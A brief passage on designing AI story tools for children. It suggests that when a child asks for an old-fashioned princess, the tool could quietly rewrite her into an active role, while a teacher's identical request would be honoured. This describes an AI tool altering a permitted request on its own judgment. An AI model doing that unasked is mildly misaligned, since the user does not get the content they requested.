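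Story tools for children require more caution, because the person who types the request is often not the one who hears the story. A teacher might reasonably ask for an old-fashioned princess to discuss with a class. If a child makes the same request, the tool could still include the princess but give her an active role in the story.
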